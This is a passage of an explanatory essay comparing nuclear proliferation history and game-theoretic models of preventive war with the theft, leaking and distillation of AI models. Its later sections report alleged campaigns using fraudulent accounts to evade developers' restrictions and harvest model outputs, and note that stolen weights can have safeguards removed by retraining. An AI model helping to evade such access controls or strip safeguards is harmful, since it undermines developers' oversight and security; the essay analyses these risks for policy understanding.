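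France was much less willing to cancel the sale to Pakistan. *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976) passed on Kissinger's objections. The French foreign minister answered in March 1976 that the sale complied with the principles the supplier countries had discussed in London, and that he saw no reason not to sign. France did not withdraw until 1978. According to Dawn, a senior American official then urged colleagues to keep quiet about the withdrawal, because President Giscard d'Estaing would be embarrassed if he seemed to have given in to Washington.

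Pakistan did not accept the decision. A member of Giscard's staff told American diplomats that Pakistan was looking for another country to supply the missing technology, according to the Wilson Center's *US Embassy Paris cable 31540 to State Department* (1978). The unfinished plant stayed an "empty shell" for decades, but Khan's laboratory had already enriched its first uranium in April 1978.

South Korea had more to lose than Pakistan because it relied on American troops for its defence and on American and Canadian companies for its reactors. Pakistan had its own enrichment programme and help from China, and from the end of 1979 Washington needed its support in the war in Afghanistan. Pressure on a supplier can close one route to the bomb, but it stops the buyer only if the other routes are also closed or would require giving up too much.

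### Help as a bargaining tool

Washington could threaten South Korea because it was already helping with the country's reactors. Rebecca Davis Gibbons defends this kind of influence in *Supply to Deny*. After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers would help only states that joined non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that the offer of nuclear technology persuaded states to join these agreements, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members accepted inspections and had more to lose if they later sought a bomb.

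This is a good argument about why countries sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but weaker evidence that they keep their promises, because Iraq, Libya and Iran all sought weapons or weapons technology in secret while they were members. North Korea joined in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, later separated plutonium, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The countries most easily persuaded to sign may also be those with the least interest in a bomb.

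A supplier also loses influence if the customer can buy elsewhere, as Gheorghe argues about competition between sellers. Conditions work best when the supplier can cut off its help. A power station needs fuel and spare parts for decades, but engineers who have learned to run an enrichment plant keep that skill after the supplier leaves. Gibbons's argument is therefore strongest for reactors and fuel, and gives little support for selling sensitive plants under any conditions.

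### Light sentences

Albright and Rietz estimate in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the Khan network had more than fifty key members. Few of them went to prison. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, was sentenced to five and a half years and served two. A South African court gave two of his associates long suspended prison sentences, so both men served mostly house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without a public charge. In Switzerland, Urs Tinner, his brother and their father pleaded guilty in 2012, and none served further time.

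Tahir, Lerch and the three Tinners spent about thirteen years in custody between them. Averaged over fifty people, that is about three months each, not counting Khan's house arrest. Tahir paid the Tinners 22.5 million Swiss francs. These figures are a reason to doubt Albright and Rietz's view that the Swiss verdict will deter others.

The Tinners' case was unusually difficult for the courts because they had also worked for the CIA. They signed a million-dollar contract with one of its front companies in June 2003, though some press accounts say they began cooperating in 2000 or 2001. The American government pressed Switzerland not to prosecute them and gave the court no legal assistance. Prosecutors need to show a judge evidence that intelligence officers may want to keep secret to protect their informants, so the methods that exposed the network also made it harder to punish. The judges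 accepted the plea bargain partly because a full trial might have collapsed.

### Copies nobody could recall

Inspectors could remove Libya's centrifuges, which American aircraft and ships took to the United States. The network's information was harder to deal with because the IAEA had found much of it in electronic form, and taking one person's copy did not show that no one else had one.

In November 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of the files seized from the Tinners, about 900,000 of them on more than 80 computer drives, saying it wanted to keep them from terrorists. The Swiss Parliament's *Affaire Tinner* established that ministers also knew the order would probably end the prosecution. A year later, according to the Swiss Parliament's 2009 report, prosecutors found copies of some of the evidence in their own files. Other governments held copies too. Swissinfo's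 *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that officials destroyed the remaining Swiss copies under IAEA supervision once the judgments were final, apart from a few documents on enrichment that the agency kept.

Nobody knows how many copies of the weapon designs existed outside government hands. The Tinners' files included a digital design for a weapon more advanced than the Chinese one found in Libya. Crail reported in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that investigators had also found this design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, and that it was uncertain whether Iran or North Korea had received it. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. Albright and Rietz wrote after the trial that the Tinners were still suspected of keeping secret designs.

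Documents were not much easier to track. According to Reuters, the IAEA found that boxes of documents from Libya's programme, some about a plant for producing plutonium, seemed to be missing, and Libya could not explain why. A missing design is less dangerous than missing plutonium because its holder still needs fissile material, but a design does not wear out as a centrifuge does.

### Procurement since Khan

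No network comparable to Khan's is known to have operated since 2003, and his former customers now buy parts for themselves using methods he developed in the 1970s, according to RUSI. Iran has built at least ten models of centrifuge. In 2010, North Korea showed an American visitor a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. RUSI warns that North Korea could itself become a supplier like Khan, since it already buys through private firms abroad.

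North Korea has become harder to monitor. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that reported on sanctions violations. Eleven governments formed a replacement, which reported in October 2025 that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024. North Korea can use that money to buy equipment without going through banks that might report the purchases.

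Other cases reported in 2025 were much smaller. In January Takeshi Ebisawa, whom American prosecutors described as a leader in Japanese organised crime, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to sell uranium and weapons-grade plutonium from Myanmar. He thought the material would go to Iran, but he was dealing with an undercover American agent. In August the press reported that Iranian nuclear scientists had visited Russian research institutes the previous year, apparently seeking technology with military uses. The reports did not establish that any technology was transferred.

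In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned of the danger of smuggling from Iran, but it did not describe a known network. These findings suggest that governments have become better at catching individual dealers, or that dealers have become less ambitious. They do not rule out a larger network, since Khan sold centrifuges for more than a decade before anyone outside his circle understood the scale of his business.

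### Bombing the enrichment plants

When all other methods fail, a government can try to destroy what the recipient has built. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, so the Americans used their largest conventional bombs. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

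Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the plants. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated up to two years. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. It could take Iran years to rebuild its large plants, but much less time to set up a small hidden one if enough machines and engineers survived.

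The attackers could not account for Iran's uranium. The IAEA estimated that when the bombing began Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. IAEA inspectors had checked the stock regularly before the strikes, but Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, and that November they still could not verify how much was left or where it was.

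Israel's bombing of Iraq's French-supplied reactor in 1981 also had mixed results. It removed one route to plutonium, but Iraq then spent a decade trying to enrich uranium in secret. Iran had far more experience of enrichment in 2025 than Iraq had in 1981. If Iran leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as its parliament is considering, inspectors will lose their right under the treaty to look for the missing uranium.

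## What do formal models say about nuclear help and preventive war?

Israel destroyed Iraq's French-supplied reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. Most states that sought nuclear weapons never faced such an attack. Political scientists use bargaining models, a branch of game theory, to work out when a government would rather fight than let a rival get the bomb. The same models can show how outside help changes that choice, although most of them take the help as given and leave out the supplier's decision to provide it.

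### Why rational governments would fight at all

War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that agreed on how a war would probably end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. In a 1995 article, James Fearon, a political scientist now at Stanford, asked why governments sometimes fight anyway, and most later models build on his article.

Suppose that A, which has nuclear weapons, and B, which does not, dispute a territory worth 100 points a year. A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and the winner would keep the whole territory. Each side would also permanently lose 5 points a year because of the war. Fighting therefore gives A 75 points a year on average and B 15. Any peaceful division that gives A between 75 and 85 is better for both. Such a range always exists, because its width equals the two sides' combined losses from war, so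 a theory has to explain why governments sometimes fail to settle inside it.

One of Fearon's explanations for war is the commitment problem, in which bargaining fails because a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. Suppose B will certainly have the bomb next year, and that this will cut A's chance of victory to 30 per cent. B could then get 65 a year by fighting, so A could keep at most 35. B can offer A the whole 100 this year and promise to be generous afterwards, but it will have no reason to keep that promise. Over ten years, A can expect at most 415 points from peace (100, then nine years at 35) and 750 from war, so it attacks. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, quote Fearon's conclusion that the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

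A gains from preventive war only if the shift in power is larger than the combined cost of war. If B's bomb cut A's chance of victory only from 80 to 72 per cent, A could still keep up to 77 points a year in peace, more than the 75 it would get by fighting.

### When nobody knows the date

Because real programmes have no fixed completion date, Bas and Coe give B a chance λ of getting the weapon each year. They assume that the two sides cannot enforce an arms control agreement, that the weapon is cheap compared with what it brings, and that A cannot make up for B's bomb by buying more conventional arms. As in Fearon's model, a war settles the dispute for good.

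To apply this to the example, suppose that A values a point next year at 0.9 of a point today. A steady 100 points a year is then worth 1,000 points now, war is worth 750, and living with a nuclear-armed B is worth 350. If A waits one more year, it can gain up to 25 points, the difference between the 100 that B might concede and the 75 from fighting. But if B gets the bomb during that year, A loses 400 points a year from now, or 360 in today's terms. A therefore attacks when

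360 × λ > 25

which means when B's chance is above 6.9 per cent a year. The average wait for the bomb is 1/λ, so A attacks if it expects B to need less than about 14 years.

Bas and Coe give the general condition. Let p be A's chance of victory before B has the bomb and p′ its chance afterwards. Let c_A and c_B be the yearly costs of war as shares of the whole stake, and δ the value of next year's points relative to this year's. A attacks if

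p − c_A + [δλ / (1 − δ)] × (p − p′ − c_A − c_B) > 1

With the figures above, this becomes 0.75 + 3.6λ > 1, which gives the same threshold.

| Average wait for B's bomb | B's chance each year | Most A can get from peace | A's value from war | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.5% | 881 | 750 | Wait |
| 20 years | 5% | 798 | 750 | Wait |
| 10 years | 10% | 692 | 750 | Attack |
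| 5 years | 20% | 582 | 750 | Attack |

Outside help raises λ, which shortens B's wait for a weapon. If help cuts the wait from 20 years to 10, A attacks a rival it would otherwise have tolerated. Cutting the wait from 40 years to 20 doesn't change A's decision, and if the wait was already 10 years, A would have attacked without the help.

The hazard in Kroenig's statistical model is the same quantity as λ. In this example λ starts at 5 per cent, and help provokes an attack if it raises λ by only about 40 per cent, a hazard ratio of about 1.4. Kroenig's estimate for states already pursuing weapons is 4.4, but his range goes down to 1.1. So even if every other number were right, we could not tell from his data whether sensitive assistance would push a rival into war.

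The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If A lost 15 points a year from war instead of 5, the threshold would rise to about 13 per cent a year, and A would tolerate B being ten years from a bomb. The assumption that war settles the dispute permanently is harder to defend, since on every official estimate the 2025 strikes on Iran only delayed its programme. Bas and Coe say that limited strikes would happen for the same reasons as full wars, though a government might have to repeat them. The motive is the same, but a strike that gains one year is worth much less than the permanent victory in the example, so A would need either to lose much less by attacking or to have a much stronger reason to attack.

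### Open help and secret help

A programme usually gets closer to success as it goes on, and Bas and Coe also study the case in which λ rises over time. A then has a reason to put off war and its losses until B is close to success, at the risk that B gets lucky and finishes early.

Suppose B's chance of success is 2 per cent in the first year and rises by two percentage points every year. A waits three years and attacks at the start of the fourth, when B's chance passes 6.9 per cent. If a supplier doubles B's chance in every year, A's response depends on whether it knows about the help.

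| | B's real chance in each year A waits | A attacks at the start of | Chance that B gets the bomb first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2%, 4%, 6% | Year 4 | 12% |
| Help that A can see | 4% | Year 2 | 4% |
| Help that A misses | 4%, 8%, 12% | Year 4 | 22% |

Help that A can see leaves B worse off than no help, because it brings the attack forward by two years. Secret help nearly doubles B's chance of success. So a recipient has good reason to hide its supplier as well as its programme, as Israel did at Dimona. Bas and Coe make the same point about progress in general. If A could watch every step, it could wait and strike just before B succeeded, but if it sees nothing, it has to spread its suspicion over many years and may never feel sure enough to act.

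Bas and Coe apply this to the end of the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that included "drop one on Stalin", yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. Others stress that the United States was unprepared for war, or that its leaders had moral doubts. Bas and Coe think that Washington also expected the Soviet Union to need much longer than it did. The Americans had not allowed for the help that Soviet spies gave their scientists, although this would explain only part of the surprise.

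Bas and Coe also find that war can break out before either side has a nuclear weapon, if one side expects the other to get it first or fears a later war over it. Their example is the Six-Day War of 1967. They think Israel's nuclear programme would have given Egypt a preventive motive, but acknowledge that the historical work behind this claim is controversial. Israel struck first, so the argument can only apply to Egypt's moves in the preceding weeks, and Egypt had other quarrels with Israel that could explain those moves.

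### Suspicion without proof

In the 2012 model, A always knows that B is trying to arm, and B doesn't choose whether to try. *Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, centres on that choice. When A can see whether B is investing in weapons, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter B, and peace follows. When A can't see this, B may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the bomb once it is built, and A, knowing this, may attack on suspicion. Neither side does best by being predictable. If B never armed, A would have no reason to attack, and B could then arm safely.

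With the numbers used above, A might need little suspicion to attack. If a secret programme would certainly produce a bomb within a year, A attacks once it thinks the probability that the programme exists is above 6.9 per cent. At that threshold, more than nine attacks in ten would hit a country that was not building a bomb. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more often states will wage it against countries that are not arming, illustrating this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Bas and Coe point out that B gets only one attempt in models of this kind, so B has nothing left to hide once A discovers the programme.

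Bas and Coe brought both kinds of uncertainty together in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). Here B decides whether to invest, and its programme has two stages. In each period B has a chance ε of moving from the first stage to the second, and a programme in the second stage has a chance λ of producing a weapon. A's intelligence services sometimes learn which stage B has reached and often learn nothing. If A finds out that B is in the second stage, it attacks. If it hears nothing for i periods after it last knew that B was in the first stage, its estimate that B has reached the second is

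S / [(1 − ε)^i + S], where S is the sum of (1 − ε)^(i−j) × ε × (1 − λ)^j for j from 1 to i

The first term in the denominator is the probability that B is still in the first stage. S is the probability that B has moved on but has not yet succeeded. A becomes steadily more alarmed even though it sees nothing happen. With ε at 20 per cent and λ at 10 per cent, A's estimate of the probability that B has moved on is 18 per cent after one year without a visible success, 59 per cent after five and 80 per cent after ten.

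If A attacked once the chance of B getting a bomb within the year reached the 6.9 per cent threshold, it would attack after six years without news. There would then be a 35 per cent chance that B was still in the first stage, in which case the war would be a mistake in the sense that A could safely have waited. (The exact threshold would be somewhat higher, since A might learn more by waiting.) If A knew that foreign help had doubled ε, for instance by supplying an enrichment plant, it would attack after two years without news. Help therefore shortens the programme and also makes every year without news more worrying.

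In these models, governments that oppose proliferation can encourage a nuclear programme by slowing it down or watching it more closely. In the earlier table, when B is ten years from a bomb, A attacks and B gets nothing. If A sabotages the programme and doubles the wait to 20 years, A no longer thinks war worthwhile, and B can carry on until it succeeds. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds missile defence and better strike forces to the list of policies that can backfire. The models don't show how often this happens, which depends on how many programmes lie close to the threshold for attack. Delay is still useful when a government would never have attacked anyway.

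Preventive war is much rarer than simple commitment-problem models predict. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that these models overpredict war because they assume states know how power will shift. If governments have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and keep revising those estimates, they have more reason to wait. This argument is plausible for slow changes such as economic growth, but less reassuring about a secret nuclear programme, where uncertainty can also cause an attack.

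Negotiated settlements also help explain why war is rare. In a later article, Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a programme is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to offer more, and a government that expects one will turn down an early offer. South Korea's agreement to give up its French plant looks like an early deal, and the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief looks like a late one. Outside help could take a country past the stage for an early, modest deal before its opponents noticed, although Bas and Coe write about timing in general and don't discuss suppliers.

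### Help as a test of skill

The models discussed so far do not specify who provides the help. William Spaniel's *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* (2022) adds a donor government that wants to stop the recipient's programme. Technical aid speeds the programme up, but it also lets the donor see how good the recipient's scientists are, so the donor can judge how much it must offer the recipient to give up the bomb.

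Some invented figures show when this could be worth doing. Suppose the recipient is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled one will give up its programme for 30 points a year and an unskilled one for 10, and a bomb in the recipient's hands would cost the donor 100 a year. If the donor can't tell which type it faces, it does best by paying 30 to either. Now suppose that technical aid reveals the recipient's skill but also raises both prices by 4, because a faster programme gives the recipient more to bargain with. The donor then pays 34 to a skilled recipient and 14 to an unskilled one, an average of 24 instead of 30.

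The test can mistake a skilled recipient for an unskilled one. Suppose this happens with one skilled recipient in ten. The donor offers it 14, it refuses, and it builds the bomb. The donor's average cost is then about 27 points, still less than 30, so it rationally gives the aid and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a bomb that it could have prevented. If the aid raised prices by 8 instead of 4, the average would be about 31, and the donor would do better to withhold it. The example illustrates the two main results in Spaniel's abstract, that donors sometimes find the information worth the bargaining strength they give up, and that a misleading sign of incompetence can cause proliferation.

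The model shows that opponents of proliferation can give technical aid without being naive. It may also help explain the link that Brown and Kaplow found between fuel-cycle aid and weapons programmes, since donors would have most to learn from countries they already suspected. Archival evidence would be needed to establish whether donors actually used aid to gather information. American analysts knew more about Libya's purchases than about its engineers' skill, and they misjudged the country, which shows that such information would have been valuable.

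The donor in Spaniel's model is very different from China in the 1980s, because China was not trying to find out how little it would have to give up to stop Pakistan from building a bomb.

### The missing supplier

In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the weapon arrives at a random time. Their other main example is the spread of muskets among the Maori of New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, where the random event represents the landing of a European ship with guns to trade. The sailors had reasons for trading with one tribe and not another, but the model leaves them out. That simplification is reasonable for a tribe wondering whether to attack its neighbour, but poor for nuclear technology, which a few governments have given to a few others after years of negotiation.

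Some of this work includes third states, usually as protectors. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, coded which nuclear powers would side with a state seeking the bomb, or with its adversaries, in a war. In Algeria's case they list the United States as an informal ally of Morocco, Algeria's rival, and China as an ally of neither side. Yet in Kroenig's data, China supplied Algeria's reprocessing technology. The coding is reasonable for their question, but it leaves out the role of China, the government that did most to change how soon Algeria could have had a bomb.

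Two other lines of work come closer to modeling a supplier, a recipient and a threatened rival together. Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou's 1996 article compared three responses to a new nuclear state: condemning it, striking it or assisting it. As in Spaniel's model, the established power that might assist is also the one that might strike. Theorists of alliances have studied a three-player game in which two states consider a pact and their common enemy can attack before it takes effect. The allies may limit the size or speed of their cooperation to avoid provoking the enemy. No well-known model seems to include all three players, give the supplier its own interests and let the recipient sell the technology on.

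The example can at least suggest what such a model would show. Suppose a supplier, S, is also hostile to A and so gains if B's bomb constrains A, as in Kroenig's theory. If S openly cuts B's wait from 20 years to 10, A attacks, and S has helped to start a war without getting B a bomb. S could try to avoid this by hiding its help or by giving less, since raising B's yearly chance of a bomb from 5 to 6.5 per cent keeps it below the threshold for attack. S could also make war more damaging for A, which would tolerate the ten-year programme if it lost 15 points a year by fighting. Weapons or a promise of protection would then be worth most to B before its programme was finished. The Soviet Union sent China missiles in 1957 as well as promising nuclear equipment, which fits this reasoning, though nothing in the Chinese archives suggests that Moscow saw it that way.

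The other omission is a second commitment problem. A recipient cannot credibly promise never to pass the technology on, because once it has the skill, the supplier has little left to withhold. This makes B's bomb worse for A. If A expected later buyers to reduce what A could keep from 35 points a year to 25, it would attack a programme that was 18 years from success, instead of waiting until the programme was about 14 years away.

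The supplier should worry too, but the model suggests it might not worry much, because the harm is distant. China first helped Pakistan 23 years after Moscow first helped China, and at the discount rate used here, a harm 23 years away counts for about 9 per cent of its size. A government could therefore foresee the whole chain and still think the help worthwhile. If a recipient could copy a technology and pass it on within days, the supplier would have no such reason to discount the harm, which matters for models of AI races.

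## How are AI models being taken and passed on today?

A trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief could pass it on within hours, whereas recipients of nuclear assistance took years to become suppliers. Nobody has publicly shown that a rival government has stolen a leading company's model. But American companies and agencies accuse Chinese firms of imitating American models by collecting millions of the models' answers, and several of the accused firms publish their own models for anyone to download.

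### An exact copy, an imitation or a copy for everyone

The models behind chatbots produce text by running a user's request through billions of learned numbers, called weights. A company sets the weights by training the model, a long and costly computation. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

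Whoever steals a model's weights has an exact copy and can run it on suitable hardware. The company can no longer monitor its use, and the thief can remove the safeguards with a little further training. Nevo thinks that the thief's other needs, such as engineers and knowledge of how the model is put together, are minor next to the cost of producing the weights. A thief therefore needs much less of the makers' tacit knowledge to use stolen weights than to use stolen centrifuge designs, but wouldn't learn from the weights how to train a better model. A government that wanted to offer the model to millions of people would also need many chips.

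Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. If the teacher gave a picture a 70 per cent chance of showing a cat and a 20 per cent chance of showing a lynx, the student also learned that the two look alike. Companies that sell access to chatbots usually reveal only the text, so outsiders mostly train on collected questions and answers. The resulting imitation is strongest in the skills that those examples cover.

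The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, usually under a licence, so anyone can get the same copy that a thief would have. Customers can use a closed model only through the company's own service or its partners'.

| Route | What the taker gets | What the taker still needs | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The model itself | Chips and engineers to run it | Almost nothing |
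| Distillation | Answers with which to train an imitation | A model of its own and chips to train it | Block new requests, but not recall old answers |
| Open-weight release | The model itself, for anyone | Chips and engineers to run it | Change the terms for later models |

### Known leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in the best-known leak of model weights, someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get all the copies removed. The damage was limited because LLaMA was weaker than the best commercial models and Meta released a successor for general download in July. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model. Mistral had given that customer the weights, and the LLaMA copy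 also seems to have come from someone with approved access, so both leaks look more like onward transfers than break-ins.

In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two incidents, one that the company discovered on 6 October and another later that month through an outside cloud provider. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* lists partly built AI models among the data that the intruders reached. According to a Taiwanese account, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks at first found no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models. It did not say that incomplete weights were involved until November.

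The Fireworks case shows that criminals reached some weights, but not that they took a complete model or passed one on. Fireworks specialises in open models, so some of the stolen weights may have been adaptations of models that anyone could already download. The company's revised account is more troubling, because Fireworks took about a month to learn that intruders had reached the files.

In January 2026, a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. He took information about chips and data centres, not model weights. His case resembles A. Q. Khan's theft in the Netherlands more closely than the leaks do, because Ding took advantage of his access as an employee to copy knowledge that his own venture could use.

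Hackers are increasingly interested in model weights, according to a September 2026 Google report described by CNN. No company has announced the theft of a leading closed model, but this is only weak evidence that none has been stolen. Nevo recalled that in the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russian intelligence had undetected access to American government departments and large firms for about 14 months. Companies may also have reasons not to disclose a theft. On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wrote to AI companies asking for their records on weight theft. Their answers could show how many cases outsiders have missed.

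### Who could steal a leading model?

Nevo's team at RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, cybersecurity firms and national security. Their report on securing model weights sorted possible attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable governments pursuing a top priority. Defences that would stop the first group might do nothing against the last. Governments can put many people on a single target, and some have privileged access to information about security flaws. China, for instance, requires researchers to tell the government about any flaw they find, and Nevo says the government passes these reports to its own hackers.

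He also thinks companies underestimate the risk that an employee will leak the weights. Suppose 50 people can read the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one would leak them.

Nevo chose the 98 per cent figure as an illustration rather than measuring it, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 per cent, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the time period and the chance of catching a thief in the act. It is a good argument for giving fewer people full access, but it doesn't establish how likely a theft is. RAND's work supports the fear that a determined government could take a leading model, but it provides no evidence that one has done so.

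### The accusations of distillation

Claims of distillation are far more common than claims of weight theft. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

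The accusations grew through the year. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned federal agencies about campaigns run mostly from China, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of taking 28 million responses, the figure in Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. A later Anthropic report, covered by Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), named at least seven Chinese developers and gave these counts:

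| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

These counts add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. The rise may partly reflect better detection, and the counts cover different firms and periods. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made almost three million requests a day. That is around 850 requests per account, or one every 100 seconds day and night, which looks like automation rather than ordinary customers.

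On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies allege that these firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training one model, because it omits the cost of the data. DeepSeek had said that the figure also excluded its earlier research.

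The public evidence that these campaigns took place is fairly good, but it comes largely from the accusers. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax before the model being trained was released. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and the American government is trying to slow China's AI industry. Both accuse the same firms, which is some further evidence, though we don't know how much the government agencies relied on the accusing companies' data.

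The number of requests also doesn't show how much the student models learned. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained an Alibaba model on 10,750 examples built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, and reported that it scored higher than an early version of o1 on a mathematics competition. A few thousand well-chosen answers may therefore improve one skill much more than millions of poor ones.

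### China's reply and the case for common practice

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to CNN, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman credited the country's progress to its own scientific strength. But in private, when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing specific. That account comes from an American official in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

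The Chinese officials have a point about the technique itself. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist, told the US Senate that academics commonly distil the big companies' models in their research, and that most people in the field accept this provided the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor (Toner, 2026). The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so much of the dispute concerns broken contracts and false identities. The accusations alone don't settle whether it is legally theft.

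Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that Chinese researchers and companies have used American models' answers to train Chinese ones, sometimes describing this in openly published papers. This evidence does not depend on Anthropic's claims. Covert campaigns through false accounts remain an allegation, although a well-supported one. The government's involvement is less certain. Official documents encourage distillation to spread cheap AI through industry, but Reuters found none telling companies to distil American models. As with Pakistan and the Khan network, a government could benefit from its experts' work without having ordered it.

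People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have done so. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data.

Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's strongest model, but gave up because the defences were too good and turned to an older one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the firm, now usually called Z.AI, has missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies have tightened their defences. If that is right, distillation mattered to its schedule. But Z.AI still released a different new model that month, so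 it could evidently make progress with what it had.

Defences also have drawbacks for legitimate customers. The September advisory recommends checking customers' identities more closely, and suggests that companies quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models. A company that suspects the wrong customer would be selling them a worse product without telling them.

### Reselling access and answers

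Grey-market resellers sell access to American models to people and firms that the developers do not serve directly, including many in China. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax ran one such service through a company whose ownership it did not disclose. Criminals also sell stolen access. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that Fireworks thinks its intruders may have wanted to sell access in this way.

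These sellers act as brokers, like the middlemen of the Khan network, but they sell different goods. A buyer of access never holds the model, and the model's developer can cut the buyer off by closing the account. A record of the model's answers, however, is an ordinary file that its owner can sell many times. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. If so, a firm can benefit from distillation without approaching the American company, and blocking the firm's accounts would not stop it.

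Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting its replies as their own. If so, the customers, including a person Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese army, sent confidential material to an American company without knowing it.

### Publishing the result

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI release the weights of many of their models. If the accusations are correct, abilities from closed American models pass to these Chinese developers and then to anyone who downloads the weights. Nuclear technology has not spread this way. Even Khan had to find each buyer, agree a price and ship the goods, whereas any number of people can download a published model without negotiating with its developer.

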